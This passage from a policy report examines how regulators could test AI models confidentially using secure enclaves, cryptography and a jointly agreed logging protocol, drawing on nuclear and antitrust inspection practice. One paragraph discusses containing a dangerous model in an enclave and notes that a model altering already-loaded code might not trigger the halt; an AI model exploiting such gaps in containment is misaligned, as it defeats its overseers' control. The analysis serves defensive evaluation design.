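Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. The model's owner has information I_M and the evaluator has information I_E. Each keeps part of its own information private, P_M for the owner and P_E for the evaluator. The evaluator needs R_E, a part of I_M, and the owner needs R_M, a part of I_E. A *privacy problem* exists if one side needs something that the other wants to hide, so that P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty. If both are non-empty, it is a *mutual privacy problem*.

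In a test with 200 unpublished questions about server software, P_M includes the model's weights, its architecture and how the provider trained it. The evaluator needs to use the model and to know which version it is testing. P_E includes the questions and the scoring method. The provider needs assurance that the evaluators are staying within agreed limits and guarding its secrets, but it doesn't need to read the questions themselves. Bucknall and colleagues count such assurances as information. The provider's need conflicts with the evaluator's privacy mainly because providers usually get this assurance by watching the evaluation. If they could get it some other way, this conflict would largely disappear.

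The risk that a provider will log an evaluator's questions already affects which tests evaluators use. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI benchmark puzzles and not on the fully secret one. They also found that proposals for better access often ignored this risk. One required the model's owner to approve all the auditor's code, and two others used cryptographic proofs but assumed the owner could see the whole audit.

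Evaluators also have little bargaining power when tests are voluntary, because a provider that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse this imbalance and endanger the model's security. BSA and CCIA Europe make much the same complaint about the EU's logging clause.

The simplest proposed solution is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the provider would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary with their secrets. An enclave can remove much of the need to trust people, though both sides would then have to trust the machine.

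### A test in an enclave, step by step

The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Anyone who copies the memory from outside the enclave gets unreadable data.

*Remote attestation* lets people elsewhere check what software is running inside. Each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before starting it. The chip then signs the resulting list of hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

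Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe similar procedures. Putting the two together, a regulator and a provider could run the 200 questions like this:

1. *Agree on the code.* The provider supplies the software that runs the model, and the regulator supplies the software that asks the questions. Each can share a dummy version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code.
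2. *Start the enclave.* One party rents a suitable machine and starts it with the agreed software. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special privileges.
3. *Check the attestation.* Each party sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a signed report containing that number (which shows that the report is new), the hashes of its software, and a public key it has just created. If any hash differs from the expected one, the party stops there.
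4. *Load the secrets.* The provider encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them, and the regulator does the same with its questions.
5. *Run the test.* The enclave runs only code that both parties have approved.
6. *Sign the result.* The chip signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The parties can publish this statement in a tamper-evident log.
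7. *Shut down.* The enclave sends the results to the agreed recipients and stops, which destroys the key to its memory.

The hashes in the third step only show that the software matches a known copy. To know what that copy does, the parties need its source code and a *reproducible build*, a process that always turns the same source code into an identical program. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

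A provider may not want to show the regulator all the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose letting the provider black out the sensitive parts if a tool confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list can include functions that do arithmetic but not ones that open a network connection. This is a good way to stop hidden code from sending out the test questions. Hidden code could still skew the test, however, because a provider could use arithmetic alone to build a filter that makes the model's answers safer.

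### What the enclave keeps and what it destroys

If the attestation is genuine, the regulator knows which programs can read its questions. By examining those programs before it sends any questions, it can confirm that none of them saves the questions outside the enclave or sends them to the provider. An order to disable the provider's logs doesn't give the regulator this assurance.

An access log is still possible. The cloud company can see that an enclave ran, for how long, and how much data went in and out. The parties can also keep a shared log of who submitted and approved each piece of code, which would give the provider some of the assurance it normally gets by watching.

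Deciding what should happen to the transcripts is harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware that could verify claims about AI models and would let each side learn only the final result of a test. This would protect secrets very well but make disputes hard to settle, because nobody could check the scoring afterwards.

The enclave could instead encrypt the transcripts for the regulator and give the provider a signed hash commitment to them, along with the number of runs. The provider could then prove it if the regulator altered an answer or left out a run. The regulator also couldn't secretly repeat the test until it got a result it liked, because the provider has to load the model each time. This would be better evidence than a log that only the regulator keeps.

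The parties should limit what the provider receives, because its hidden code could leak information about the questions through a detailed result. A score out of 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than eight bits, or about one letter of text. A list of 200 scores with ten decimal places each could carry a lot more.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*TRUCE* (2024) presented an early open-source platform for private tests. It gave the owners of models and datasets five options: trust the model's owner, trust the dataset's owner, trust a third party, use an enclave, or use cryptography to compute the result jointly.

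Also in 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave with staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the participants used public stand-ins for their secrets, with GPT-2 as the model and five rows from a biology dataset as the test. They ran the test on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work, in Microsoft's cloud.

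The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest writing and approving the computation. The pilot's five rows of data were too few to show how long a large test would take, but the pilot suggested that human work would cause more delay than computing. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still described legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

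Schnabl and colleagues measured the computing cost more thoroughly. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested knowledge, summarising and toxic answers. Their enclave, on Amazon's cloud, couldn't use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
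|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four ordinary processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four ordinary processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it more than doubled the cost because it required a larger rented machine. Running the model without a GPU raised the cost much more. At these prices, running it in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7, but that matches the table row without an enclave.

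If the 200 answers about server software again average 2,000 words, they come to roughly 600,000 tokens. This prototype enclave would take nearly four days to write them, compared with 50 minutes on the GPU. The enclave would cost about $35 and the GPU about 70 cents, so a regulator could easily afford either.

The enclave's effect on the model's performance is more worrying. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit the enclave's limited memory. It scored 51.4% on the knowledge benchmark there, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. The GPU version also had room for longer prompts, so compression may not explain the whole gap. Still, a regulator that tested a compressed model for dangerous abilities might underestimate those of the original.

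The 2026 test used a GPU enclave and real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced it for Google DeepMind in August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Two evaluators took part:

- *AVERI*, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium. They covered hazards such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them.
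- *Singapore's AI Safety Institute* used its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and scored them themselves, so running the test in an enclave didn't prevent AVERI from having its own record.

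Isaac and two colleagues state without qualification that Google can't see the evaluators' prompts. All three also co-wrote the technical report by Trask and colleagues, which supports a weaker claim. Some of the software that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or have it checked against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because these require private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the set-up.

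The test therefore showed that a major developer and outside evaluators were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave, but not that AVERI would have caught Google if Google had cheated. The technical report gives no scores, and its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from Nvidia, not from a measurement made during the test.

NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the assets of both developers and data owners, and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

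Some companies already use enclaves to keep themselves from seeing customers' prompts. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions Microsoft has approved. It also mentions that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. If a provider offered its strongest model through such a service, an evaluator could test the model as an ordinary customer and keep the test questions private.

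### What the parties still have to trust

The chip's manufacturer could break the scheme. If its secret numbers or certification keys leaked, an attacker could forge an attestation for a machine that records everything. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every user, which makes it hard to target one victim, but this doesn't help against a flaw that affects everyone.

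Running the test on two manufacturers' chips would give the regulator a more trustworthy result but weaken confidentiality. Schnabl and colleagues note that people could then choose which attestation to believe, but that a flaw in either chip could expose the secrets.

The agreed software may have flaws too. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation can confirm that the intended software is running but not that it has no vulnerabilities or backdoors. For example, the security company Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them serious, in WhatsApp's system for running AI in enclaves (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One was that the system loaded some of its settings after computing the hash, so an insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings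 to load malicious code without changing the hash.

The security firm NCC Group (2025) reported more reassuring results for Confidential Space, the Google platform that later hosted the 2026 test. It found no major vulnerabilities in the platform's design or implementation. But its assessment couldn't cover the proprietary model software that Google later ran on the platform. Such reviews are also too slow to repeat for each test. NCC Group's separate review (2025) of Private AI Compute, Google's enclave service for AI, took 100 person-days and still excluded the underlying platform.

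Physical access is the hardest problem when the provider owns the machines. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken enclave protections. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that current designs usually give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and that the machines need enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering.

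The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude against the customer, and neither has much reason to. This argument is much weaker when the cloud company is also being tested. Google controlled the machine and had an interest in the result. Nothing suggests that it attacked its own enclave, and being caught would have been very embarrassing. But a regulator that might fine a provider shouldn't have to rely on that deterrent.

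If the regulator hosted the machine instead, the provider would have the same worry about its weights. A data centre that neither side controls would be better, with tamper-evident enclosures that both can inspect. The 2024 pilot came closer to this than the 2026 test because it ran in Microsoft's cloud rather than Anthropic's or the UK institute's. An enclave at a neutral site would be one way to build the "controlled evaluation environments" that CCIA Europe proposed to the Commission.

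Even a perfect enclave can't show that the public gets the model the regulator tested. Schnabl and colleagues' design therefore also runs the public service in an enclave, so that each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary says that it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running, and that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype.

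### Replacing the chip with mathematics

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip. With homomorphic encryption, the provider could run the model on encrypted questions without being able to read them, and the weights would stay on its servers. But this alone wouldn't show which model had produced the answers.

*Secure multiparty computation*, the fifth option in *TRUCE*, splits each secret into random-looking pieces. Suppose the regulator's secret number is 5 and the provider's is 7. The regulator splits 5 into 2 and 3, keeps the 2 and sends the 3 to the provider. The provider splits 7 into 1 and 6, sends the 1 and keeps the 6. The regulator adds its pieces to get 3, the provider adds its pieces to get 9, and the two results add up to the correct answer, 12. (Real systems use remainders, as in the earlier key-splitting example, so that a piece reveals nothing about the size of the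 secret.)

Addition is fast because each side can do it alone. To multiply two secrets, the sides normally have to exchange more messages, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every token it generates.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince the regulator that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. However, the provider normally has to read the question to compute the answer and the proof, so this method doesn't keep the test secret from the provider.

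| Method | Hides the questions from the provider | Hides the weights from the evaluator | Shows which model answered | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the chip, code and site are sound | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, on the same conditions | Needs trusted hardware, and struggles with the largest models |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Far more computation than running the model normally |
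| Secure multiparty computation | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Heavy traffic between the two sides |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Yes | Very slow to produce |

Schnabl and colleagues say zero-knowledge methods are orders of magnitude slower than their enclave. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary, producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. Researchers have been closing this gap, and the summary describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible "in coming years".

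Even a modest slowdown would be a problem for a regulator with a deadline. If proving a ten-second answer took 1,000 times as long as generating it, each proof would take nearly three hours, and proofs for all 200 answers would take more than three weeks on the same hardware. The regulator could demand proofs only for randomly chosen answers, as in *IMMACULATE*, and ten proofs would take a little over a day. But an enclave is currently the only practical way to hide both the questions and a large model.

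### Which tests suit an enclave

An enclave works best for a fixed set of questions, because the parties can review the code once and load all the questions together, and the provider needs only a score. People can grade the answers afterwards, as AVERI's staff did. If another AI model grades them, it should also run inside the enclave.

The main obstacle is the size of the model. A model that takes up a terabyte needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary says that current enclaves usually aren't practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. These are the models that regulators have most reason to test. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of chips, but OpenMined's report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the AI system.

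Long agent tasks are harder to run in an enclave because every tool the agent uses adds software for the parties to review. Hidden code could also send out the questions over an open internet connection. The regulator could run the tools and watch the agent on its own machines, and let the enclave exchange encrypted messages only with those machines. The provider would want to limit how much data could leave the enclave, since someone could use the same channel to copy the weights.

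Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also contain a dangerous model. They suggest that if the model tampered with its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt immediately. This seems optimistic, because they describe the chip's report as covering software as it loads, so a model that altered a program already in memory might not trigger the halt. They also warn that someone could change a badly configured enclave after it has sent out its signed hash.

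In human red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave and choose each prompt after reading the last answer, so the parties can't approve the test in advance. An enclave can still keep the conversation private, and Schnabl and colleagues' design includes private conversations with a model. But the provider would lose its usual way of checking that the testers stay within the agreed limits. An automated monitor inside the enclave could do some of that checking and send the provider only the category of each alert.

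Inspecting a model's internals is the worst fit for an enclave. Researchers who study a model's internal activity often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and the provider would have to approve the code for each new analysis. If every approval took as long as it did in the 2024 pilot, 50 analyses would take almost 24 hours of meetings. The code would also show the provider what the researchers suspect, unless they blacked out the revealing parts. Detailed measurements could leak the weights to the researchers, so the provider would want to restrict the output to summaries, which might leave out what the researchers needed to see. Here a regulator may do better to accept that the provider will learn something about its methods, and save the enclave for questions it wants to reuse.

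## What would a jointly agreed logging protocol contain?

A jointly agreed logging protocol would specify which logs of a test the provider keeps, which it encrypts so that it can't read them alone, and which it switches off. It would also specify who may open an encrypted log, for what reasons, and how long the log is kept. BSA proposed the idea in one sentence, where it said what the protocol should protect but not how. Elsewhere in its submission, BSA suggests "joint testing protocols" and API access "with audit trails" as alternatives to handing over model weights, again without details.

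The clauses below are therefore this report's own proposals. They draw on how providers and evaluators work today and on three older inspection regimes. Neither BSA nor the Commission has endorsed them.

### Inspectors who already share a record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, sometimes shares instruments with the plant operators it inspects. In an automated plant, this can be cheaper than installing a second set of equipment and can expose inspectors to less radiation. In its guide for states, the IAEA (2014) accepts this "joint use" if it can still verify independently and authenticate the data.

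*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the conditions under which the IAEA and an operator can share equipment. The equipment stays under seal, and the operator can access it only when an inspector is present. The IAEA approves and installs every software update. The operator shouldn't see the readings until it has declared how much material it has, because every measurement has some error, and an operator who knew the reading could adjust its declaration to take advantage of that.

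Operators often find these limits frustrating and ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, so the IAEA has to treat them as potential adversaries. It assumes they know everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. In an AI evaluation, the provider and the evaluator could each make this assumption about the other, since the provider also has reason to doubt the evaluator's log.

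The comparison with nuclear inspection fails for test questions, because an unpublished question loses much of its value once the provider has read it, whereas a fuel rod is still good evidence after the operator has looked at it. Tolk and Zendel count any data that leaves a sealed enclosure unencrypted as shared with the operator. By that standard, the provider has received every prompt its servers decrypt, whether or not it logs them.

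Inspectors of nuclear warheads would need to confirm a fact without seeing the data behind it. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes an "information barrier", a device the two countries had been developing together since 2007. It measures the gamma radiation from an object, works out the ratio of two forms of plutonium, and reports only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold. Inspectors can confirm that the plutonium is weapons-grade without learning its exact composition. The partners tested the device on real plutonium in 2012 and then modified it to improve its accuracy, but they still called it a research tool in 2015.

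A logging protocol could use the same principle for simple facts, such as whether the provider and the evaluator counted the same number of requests. The principle would help much less in a dispute about scoring, because a device can't determine whether an answer gave dangerous help by comparing a ratio with a threshold. Unlike the warhead device, which protects the inspected side's secrets, a logging protocol mainly has to protect the inspector's.

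The two countries' field exercise may be more useful here than their device. In 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment that stood in for a fictional country's warhead store. Their hosts had instructions to put security first, so they withheld the building plans and described the site ambiguously. The inspectors left without a clear picture of the site or a suitable plan for their measurements. The two countries concluded that inspectors shouldn't expect substantial negotiations at the point of inspection, and that a host may need considerable time to change its procedures. Both conclusions are reasons to settle the logging terms before a test starts.

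Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish trusting the other side from being confident that one could detect a change in its behaviour, and zero data retention relies only on trust.

The European Commission has relevant experience from its antitrust inspections. Under its *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), inspectors who run out of time at a company's offices can copy the remaining data, seal it in an envelope and take it to Brussels. They invite the company to be present when they open the envelope and search the data. They can also return the envelope unopened or leave it with the company until a later visit. At the end of the inspection, they wipe their own storage media, and the company receives a copy of everything they have added to the file.

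Nexans, a cable maker, challenged the European Commission's practice of copying data and examining it later in Brussels. The data included a hard drive and certain emails, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the company's appeal in *Nexans France and Nexans v European Commission* (2020).

Antitrust inspectors let the company watch them work as long as it doesn't interfere. This does little harm, because the company already knows what its documents say and has a duty to preserve them. In an AI evaluation, the secret questions belong to the Commission, so the envelope arrangement has to be reversed, with the provider able to store the envelope but not to open it without the Commission. Still, antitrust practice weakens the case for hiding everything from a provider, even who connected and when.

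### The main clauses

The core of the protocol would be a list of records with a default for each. In the table, "kept" means that the provider can read the record as usual. "Sealed" means that the provider's gateway encrypts the record as it writes it. The key is split so that using it requires both the Commission and one other party, either the provider or a neutral holder.

| Record | Default | Who can read it during the test | How long it lasts |
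|---|---|---|---|
| Time, key, network address, model version and request ID | Kept | The provider's security staff | One year |
| Token counts | Kept as rounded hourly totals | The provider's security and billing staff | One year |
| Prompts and answers | Sealed | Nobody, unless the Commission takes part | Until the case is over |
| Names of the files that evaluators open | Sealed | Nobody, unless the Commission takes part | Until the case is over |
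| Amount of data leaving the machines that hold the weights | Kept | The provider's security staff | One year |
| Misuse flags | Off for plain questions, category-only alerts for agents with tools | The provider's on-call staff | 30 days |
| Processing times and errors | Kept as hourly averages | The provider's engineers | 30 days |

Switching off the content log would expose less than sealing it. But then nobody would have a record of prompts sent by a thief using an evaluator's key, because the evaluator's own log covers only the evaluator's requests. A sealed copy also gives an arbitrator something to compare with the evaluator's log. However, sealing leaves encrypted questions on disk, and the Commission has to rely on the provider's gateway to seal them properly. For a short test with a few valuable questions and no tools, switching the log off may still be better.

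The protocol needs a separate rule for a model's raw reasoning because the provider keeps that reasoning secret. The gateway could seal it in a separate record that no one can open without the provider.

Every hour, the Commission sends the neutral holder a root (the single fingerprint that fixes its log so far) and the number of requests made with each key. The provider sends its own count. The neutral holder releases both counts together, because a side that saw the other's count first could adjust its own to match. The IAEA withholds its readings for the same reason. If the evaluators' log stops working, their scripts should stop sending questions until it is running again.

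*Stopping and opening.* The provider may block a key or pause an agent at once if it sees a danger to its own systems or anyone else's. It has to give the Commission a reason within an hour, and the lost time is added to the test. Opening a sealed record is a separate matter, and the parties may do it only for reasons they have listed in advance:

- *The counts differ.* An examiner appointed by the neutral holder reads the unexplained records.
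- *An agent may have reached an outside system.* The examiner reads that agent's records and gives the provider what it needs to contain the harm and warn those affected.
- *The provider disputes the result.* Its outside experts read the disputed records under the rules on access to the Commission's file.
- *A court or a law requires disclosure.* Whoever receives the order tells the other parties first, if the law allows it.

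Each time someone opens records, a log entry lists their name, their reason and the records they opened. All parties receive the entry within an hour. Anthropic allows itself two business days to notify customers, which would be too slow for a ten-day test.

The parties name an arbiter for disputes before the test starts. BSA asked for an independent procedural arbiter in the Commission's AI cases, modelled on antitrust procedure, but the final regulation doesn't provide for one. The protocol's arbiter would only decide, within 24 hours, whether one of the listed reasons applies and which records it covers. If the Commission refuses to open a record that the arbiter has told it to open, it can't use that part of the test as evidence. If the provider reads something it had no right to read, the Commission can replace the exposed questions and extend the test.

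*Deletion.* The IAEA often leaves part of a material sample at the plant under seal, and the operator can put it back into production once the laboratory results are satisfactory. Similarly, the sealed copy of a test could be kept until the Commission closes the case or the time for challenging its decision has passed. Nobody can open any copy of the prompts and answers without the Commission's share of the key, so the Commission can make every copy unreadable by destroying its share. The provider can do the same for the raw reasoning.

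The protocol could include a half-day trial run with public questions, in which the parties create a false count, block a key and open a sealed record. The IAEA may hold field trials before it starts unannounced inspections at a plant, to check that the operator can let inspectors in quickly enough. The Commission could also put an invented phrase in 100 of the prompts and then watch the provider's staff search their systems for it. This search could find copies in a forgotten debugging tool or a backup, but probably not one that somebody had deliberately hidden. Antitrust inspectors can already have a company's staff run specific commands and supply log files that show how they did it, according to the European Commission.

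After the trial, the provider shouldn't change the gateway's software until the test is over, except to fix an urgent fault, and should tell the Commission about any change.

### A stolen key on day six

Suppose the Commission runs a ten-day test. Five evaluators, each with their own key, send 40,000 requests in total, and each request contains a different question. Their scripts run around the clock and send about 167 requests an hour, or 33 per evaluator. The Commission sends one root an hour, or 240 in all. It could therefore secretly rewrite at most about 167 records before the next root fixes them. With one root a day, it could rewrite up to 4,000.

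In the first hour of day six, somebody uses the third evaluator's key to make 200 extra requests. The parties have these records:

| Record | What it contains for that hour | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's access log | 367 requests from the Commission's network, 233 of them with the third key | The provider |
| The Commission's count | 167 requests, 33 of them with the third key | Every party, once both counts are in |
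| The evaluators' log | The text of 167 exchanges | The Commission |
| The sealed copy | 367 encrypted exchanges | Nobody yet |

When the neutral holder releases the two counts shortly after 1 a.m., the provider can see that 200 requests, all from one key, are unexplained. It blocks that key, and the other four evaluators continue testing.

The access log can't show whether a thief broke into the third evaluator's laptop, which would explain why the network address looks normal, or the evaluator's script malfunctioned and sent 200 questions a second time without logging them.

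A difference in the counts is a listed reason for opening records, so nobody has to ask the arbiter. The request IDs identify the 200 exchanges missing from the evaluators' log. The Commission and the neutral holder open those exchanges, and the examiner reads them. The provider can't read them yet, because if the script was at fault, they will all be test questions. In that case, the examiner tells the provider only that the requests were duplicates. If the requests came from a thief, the examiner removes any test questions the thief had copied and gives the provider the rest, so that it knows what the thief asked for and received.

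The provider might then ask to open all 800 requests made with the key on day five, in case the thief had been active earlier. The count rule doesn't cover this, because that day's counts matched, so the arbiter has to decide. The request is reasonable, since a thief who controlled the laptop could also have added requests to the evaluator's log, but opening all 800 would be excessive. The arbiter could have the examiner read 40 of them, chosen at random, without showing the provider any of the evaluator's questions. If 80 of the 800 came from the thief, the sample would miss them all about one time in 75.

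If the script was at fault and the evaluator starts again two hours later, about 67 questions go out late, and the provider has learned nothing about their content. A theft does more damage. The third evaluator has sent about 4,000 questions, and the Commission should treat the other 4,000, which are on the laptop, as leaked. The Commission can replace them with questions from its reserve, or drop them and finish with 36,000, which would widen the margin of error by about 5%. The answers it already has are still valid, but it can't safely reuse any of that evaluator's 8,000 questions, a fifth of the test.

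If all logging had been off, the provider would have had no count to compare with the Commission's. At 200 an hour, the thief could have made 24,000 requests by the end of the test. If there had been an access log but no sealed copy, the provider could have blocked the key, but the parties would have had trouble telling a theft from a faulty script. A cautious provider might then have stopped all five evaluators.

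### How token counts can give a test away

Providers usually charge by the token, so they have a reason to record the exact length of each prompt. From these lengths alone, a provider may be able to recognise a test it already has, such as a public one.

Suppose a public test has 500 questions of between 100 and 299 tokens, with all 200 lengths equally common. The provider learns very little from one prompt of 187 tokens, because two or three of the test's questions probably have that length and so do many other prompts. It learns much more from five prompts in a row if the evaluator sends the questions in their published order. Five unrelated prompts would match the lengths of a particular run of five questions with a probability of (1/200)⁵, and the test has 496 such runs, so an accidental match would happen about once in 650 million tries. Adding the same instruction to every question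 doesn't hide the pattern, because the differences between the lengths stay the same.

Nuclear inspectors have a comparable problem. Tolk and Zendel say that when one sensor triggers another, such as when a motion detector starts a camera, the trigger signal has to be disguised. A facility operator who could observe it might learn how sensitive the detector is.

The gateway could round each length up to a multiple of 256 before recording it. Every prompt in the public test would then appear as either 256 or 512 tokens, and a run of five unrelated prompts would match the test at about 63 of the 496 possible starting positions. But rounding isn't enough to hide a longer run, because forty rounded lengths in order would match by accident only about once in 30,000 tries.

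The evaluators should shuffle the questions, and the gateway should record only a rounded hourly total of their lengths for each key. The evaluators should also mix in some unrelated questions, because the total length of a complete public test could identify it. The gateway should record answer lengths the same way. The provider's servers still need exact counts while they process each request, but the gateway doesn't have to save them, and the provider can bill from the totals. Hourly totals would still expose a thief copying the model's answers on a large scale.

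Padding the prompts with extra text would hide their real length from the gateway as well, but it might change the model's answers.

### Putting the terms into an access decision

The Commission could use most of these terms without new legislation. Before it requests access, the AI Office "may" start a structured dialogue under Article 92(7). According to the European Commission's online text, the dialogue is for gathering information about the provider's testing, safeguards and other internal procedures for reducing systemic risk. Although the dialogue isn't a negotiation, logging is arguably one of those procedures, so officials could ask which logs exist, who reads them and whether the gateway can seal them. They could then ask the provider to comment on a draft of the terms.

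The agreed terms would go into the decision that requests access. Article 2(1) of the European Commission's 2026 regulation requires this decision to specify the "technical means, tools, components, and conditions" of access. Article 2(3) covers the logs that the provider must switch off. Article 14(4) could cover the hourly counts, because under it the Commission defines how the parties share information in real time or near real time.

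The decision would impose duties on the provider, but the protocol also needs promises from the Commission, such as sending a root every hour and helping to open records. The Commission should write these promises into the same decision, so that the provider can cite them in court if there is a dispute. It can include the experts' duties in their terms of appointment. The regulation already lets it dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. The neutral holder, the examiner and the arbiter would need contracts.

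The sealed log is the hardest part to impose, because Article 2(3) allows the Commission to have logging disabled but doesn't clearly allow the Commission to make a provider build a new kind of log. The Commission could argue that a sealed log is one of the "tools" or "conditions" of access. If the provider agrees to build one, the question probably won't arise.

### Would negotiating weaken the regulator?

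A company under investigation has reason to negotiate slowly. BSA asked for a rule requiring the European Commission to hold a structured dialogue before every access decision, which would have given providers more opportunity to delay. The Commission left the dialogue optional.

The Commission could also publish default terms that apply if the parties haven't agreed within, say, five working days. Under the default, the provider would switch off its content log and keep its access log with rounded token totals. It would have no sealed copy and couldn't have anything opened during the test. Most providers would do better by agreeing, and so would the Commission, which would gain a second record to support its own. The default relies only on the power to disable logs, so a provider couldn't block it by refusing to build anything. The Commission would still have to explain in each case why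 switching off the content log was necessary.

Antitrust inspectors have shown that an authority can respect a company's rights without waiting for its consent. They accept only a short delay while the company consults its lawyers, and they can enter the building before the lawyers arrive. An AI provider must give access within the time limit in the Commission's decision. It can ask for an extension, but the Commission must consider whether that would harm the investigation. Delay also doesn't help the provider outlast the limitation period for a fine. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, although the total normally can't exceed ten years.

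A provider could still use the five days to change the model. In antitrust cases, a company that deletes evidence after receiving an inspection decision risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover. The 2026 regulation on AI evaluations does not impose a similar duty to preserve a model. The Commission should therefore ask for a copy or a hash of the current version as soon as talks begin, though the provider might refuse until the Commission adopts an access decision.

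Negotiating can also reveal part of the method. To agree on terms, the provider has to know how many keys the evaluators need, how fast they will send requests, and whether they will use agents with tools. A request for agents with internet access and weakened safeguards strongly suggests a hacking test. The Commission could reveal less by agreeing on a few standard sets of terms with each large provider before it suspects anything in particular, much as the IAEA settles the arrangements for each plant in advance. It would then only have to pick one set for each test.

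The Commission could hide its plans a little more by asking for 60,000 requests and using only 40,000. It couldn't always demand the broadest access, because access has to fit the evaluation's objectives, which the Commission has to state.

Small providers might struggle with the cost of the protocol, mainly for staff. Someone at the provider would have to be reachable for all 240 hours, which is 30 eight-hour shifts, and engineers would have to add the sealing software to the gateway. Storage would cost less, because the 40,000 sealed records would take up about 2.6 GB if the gateway padded each to 64 KB, and the 240 roots would take up less than 8 KB. The Commission could supply the sealing software and pay the neutral holder. A small provider could also choose the default terms, which need much less new software. If the model's weights are public, the evaluators can run the model themselves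 and don't need the protocol.

If the European Commission continues an antitrust inspection in Brussels, the company can claim reimbursement for the extra costs this causes, and the Commission's *Inspections* page links to a note on the subject. But reimbursement can lead to litigation. EU Law Radar's *Case C-726/26 P, Red Bull v Commission* describes a pending appeal about the bill for an inspection that began at Red Bull's offices in March 2023 and continued in Brussels that summer. A protocol should therefore set the reimbursement amounts, or at least a formula for them, before the test.

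An agreed protocol can still allow unannounced tests. The provider always learns of the first test from the request for access, but the Commission may want to test again without warning a few weeks later to find out whether the provider has changed the model. According to the IAEA, unannounced inspections depend on procedures that everyone has agreed on beforehand. At some plants, inspectors arrive at the gate with a written notification, and staff let them in under rules that the national authority has already approved.

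The IAEA also chooses some inspection dates at random and gives little notice, often less than a day. To make this work, the operator reports its stock to a secure electronic mailbox, normally every day, with digital signatures and time stamps. It then holds the reported material for an agreed period, normally one to three working days, so inspectors have time to come and check it.

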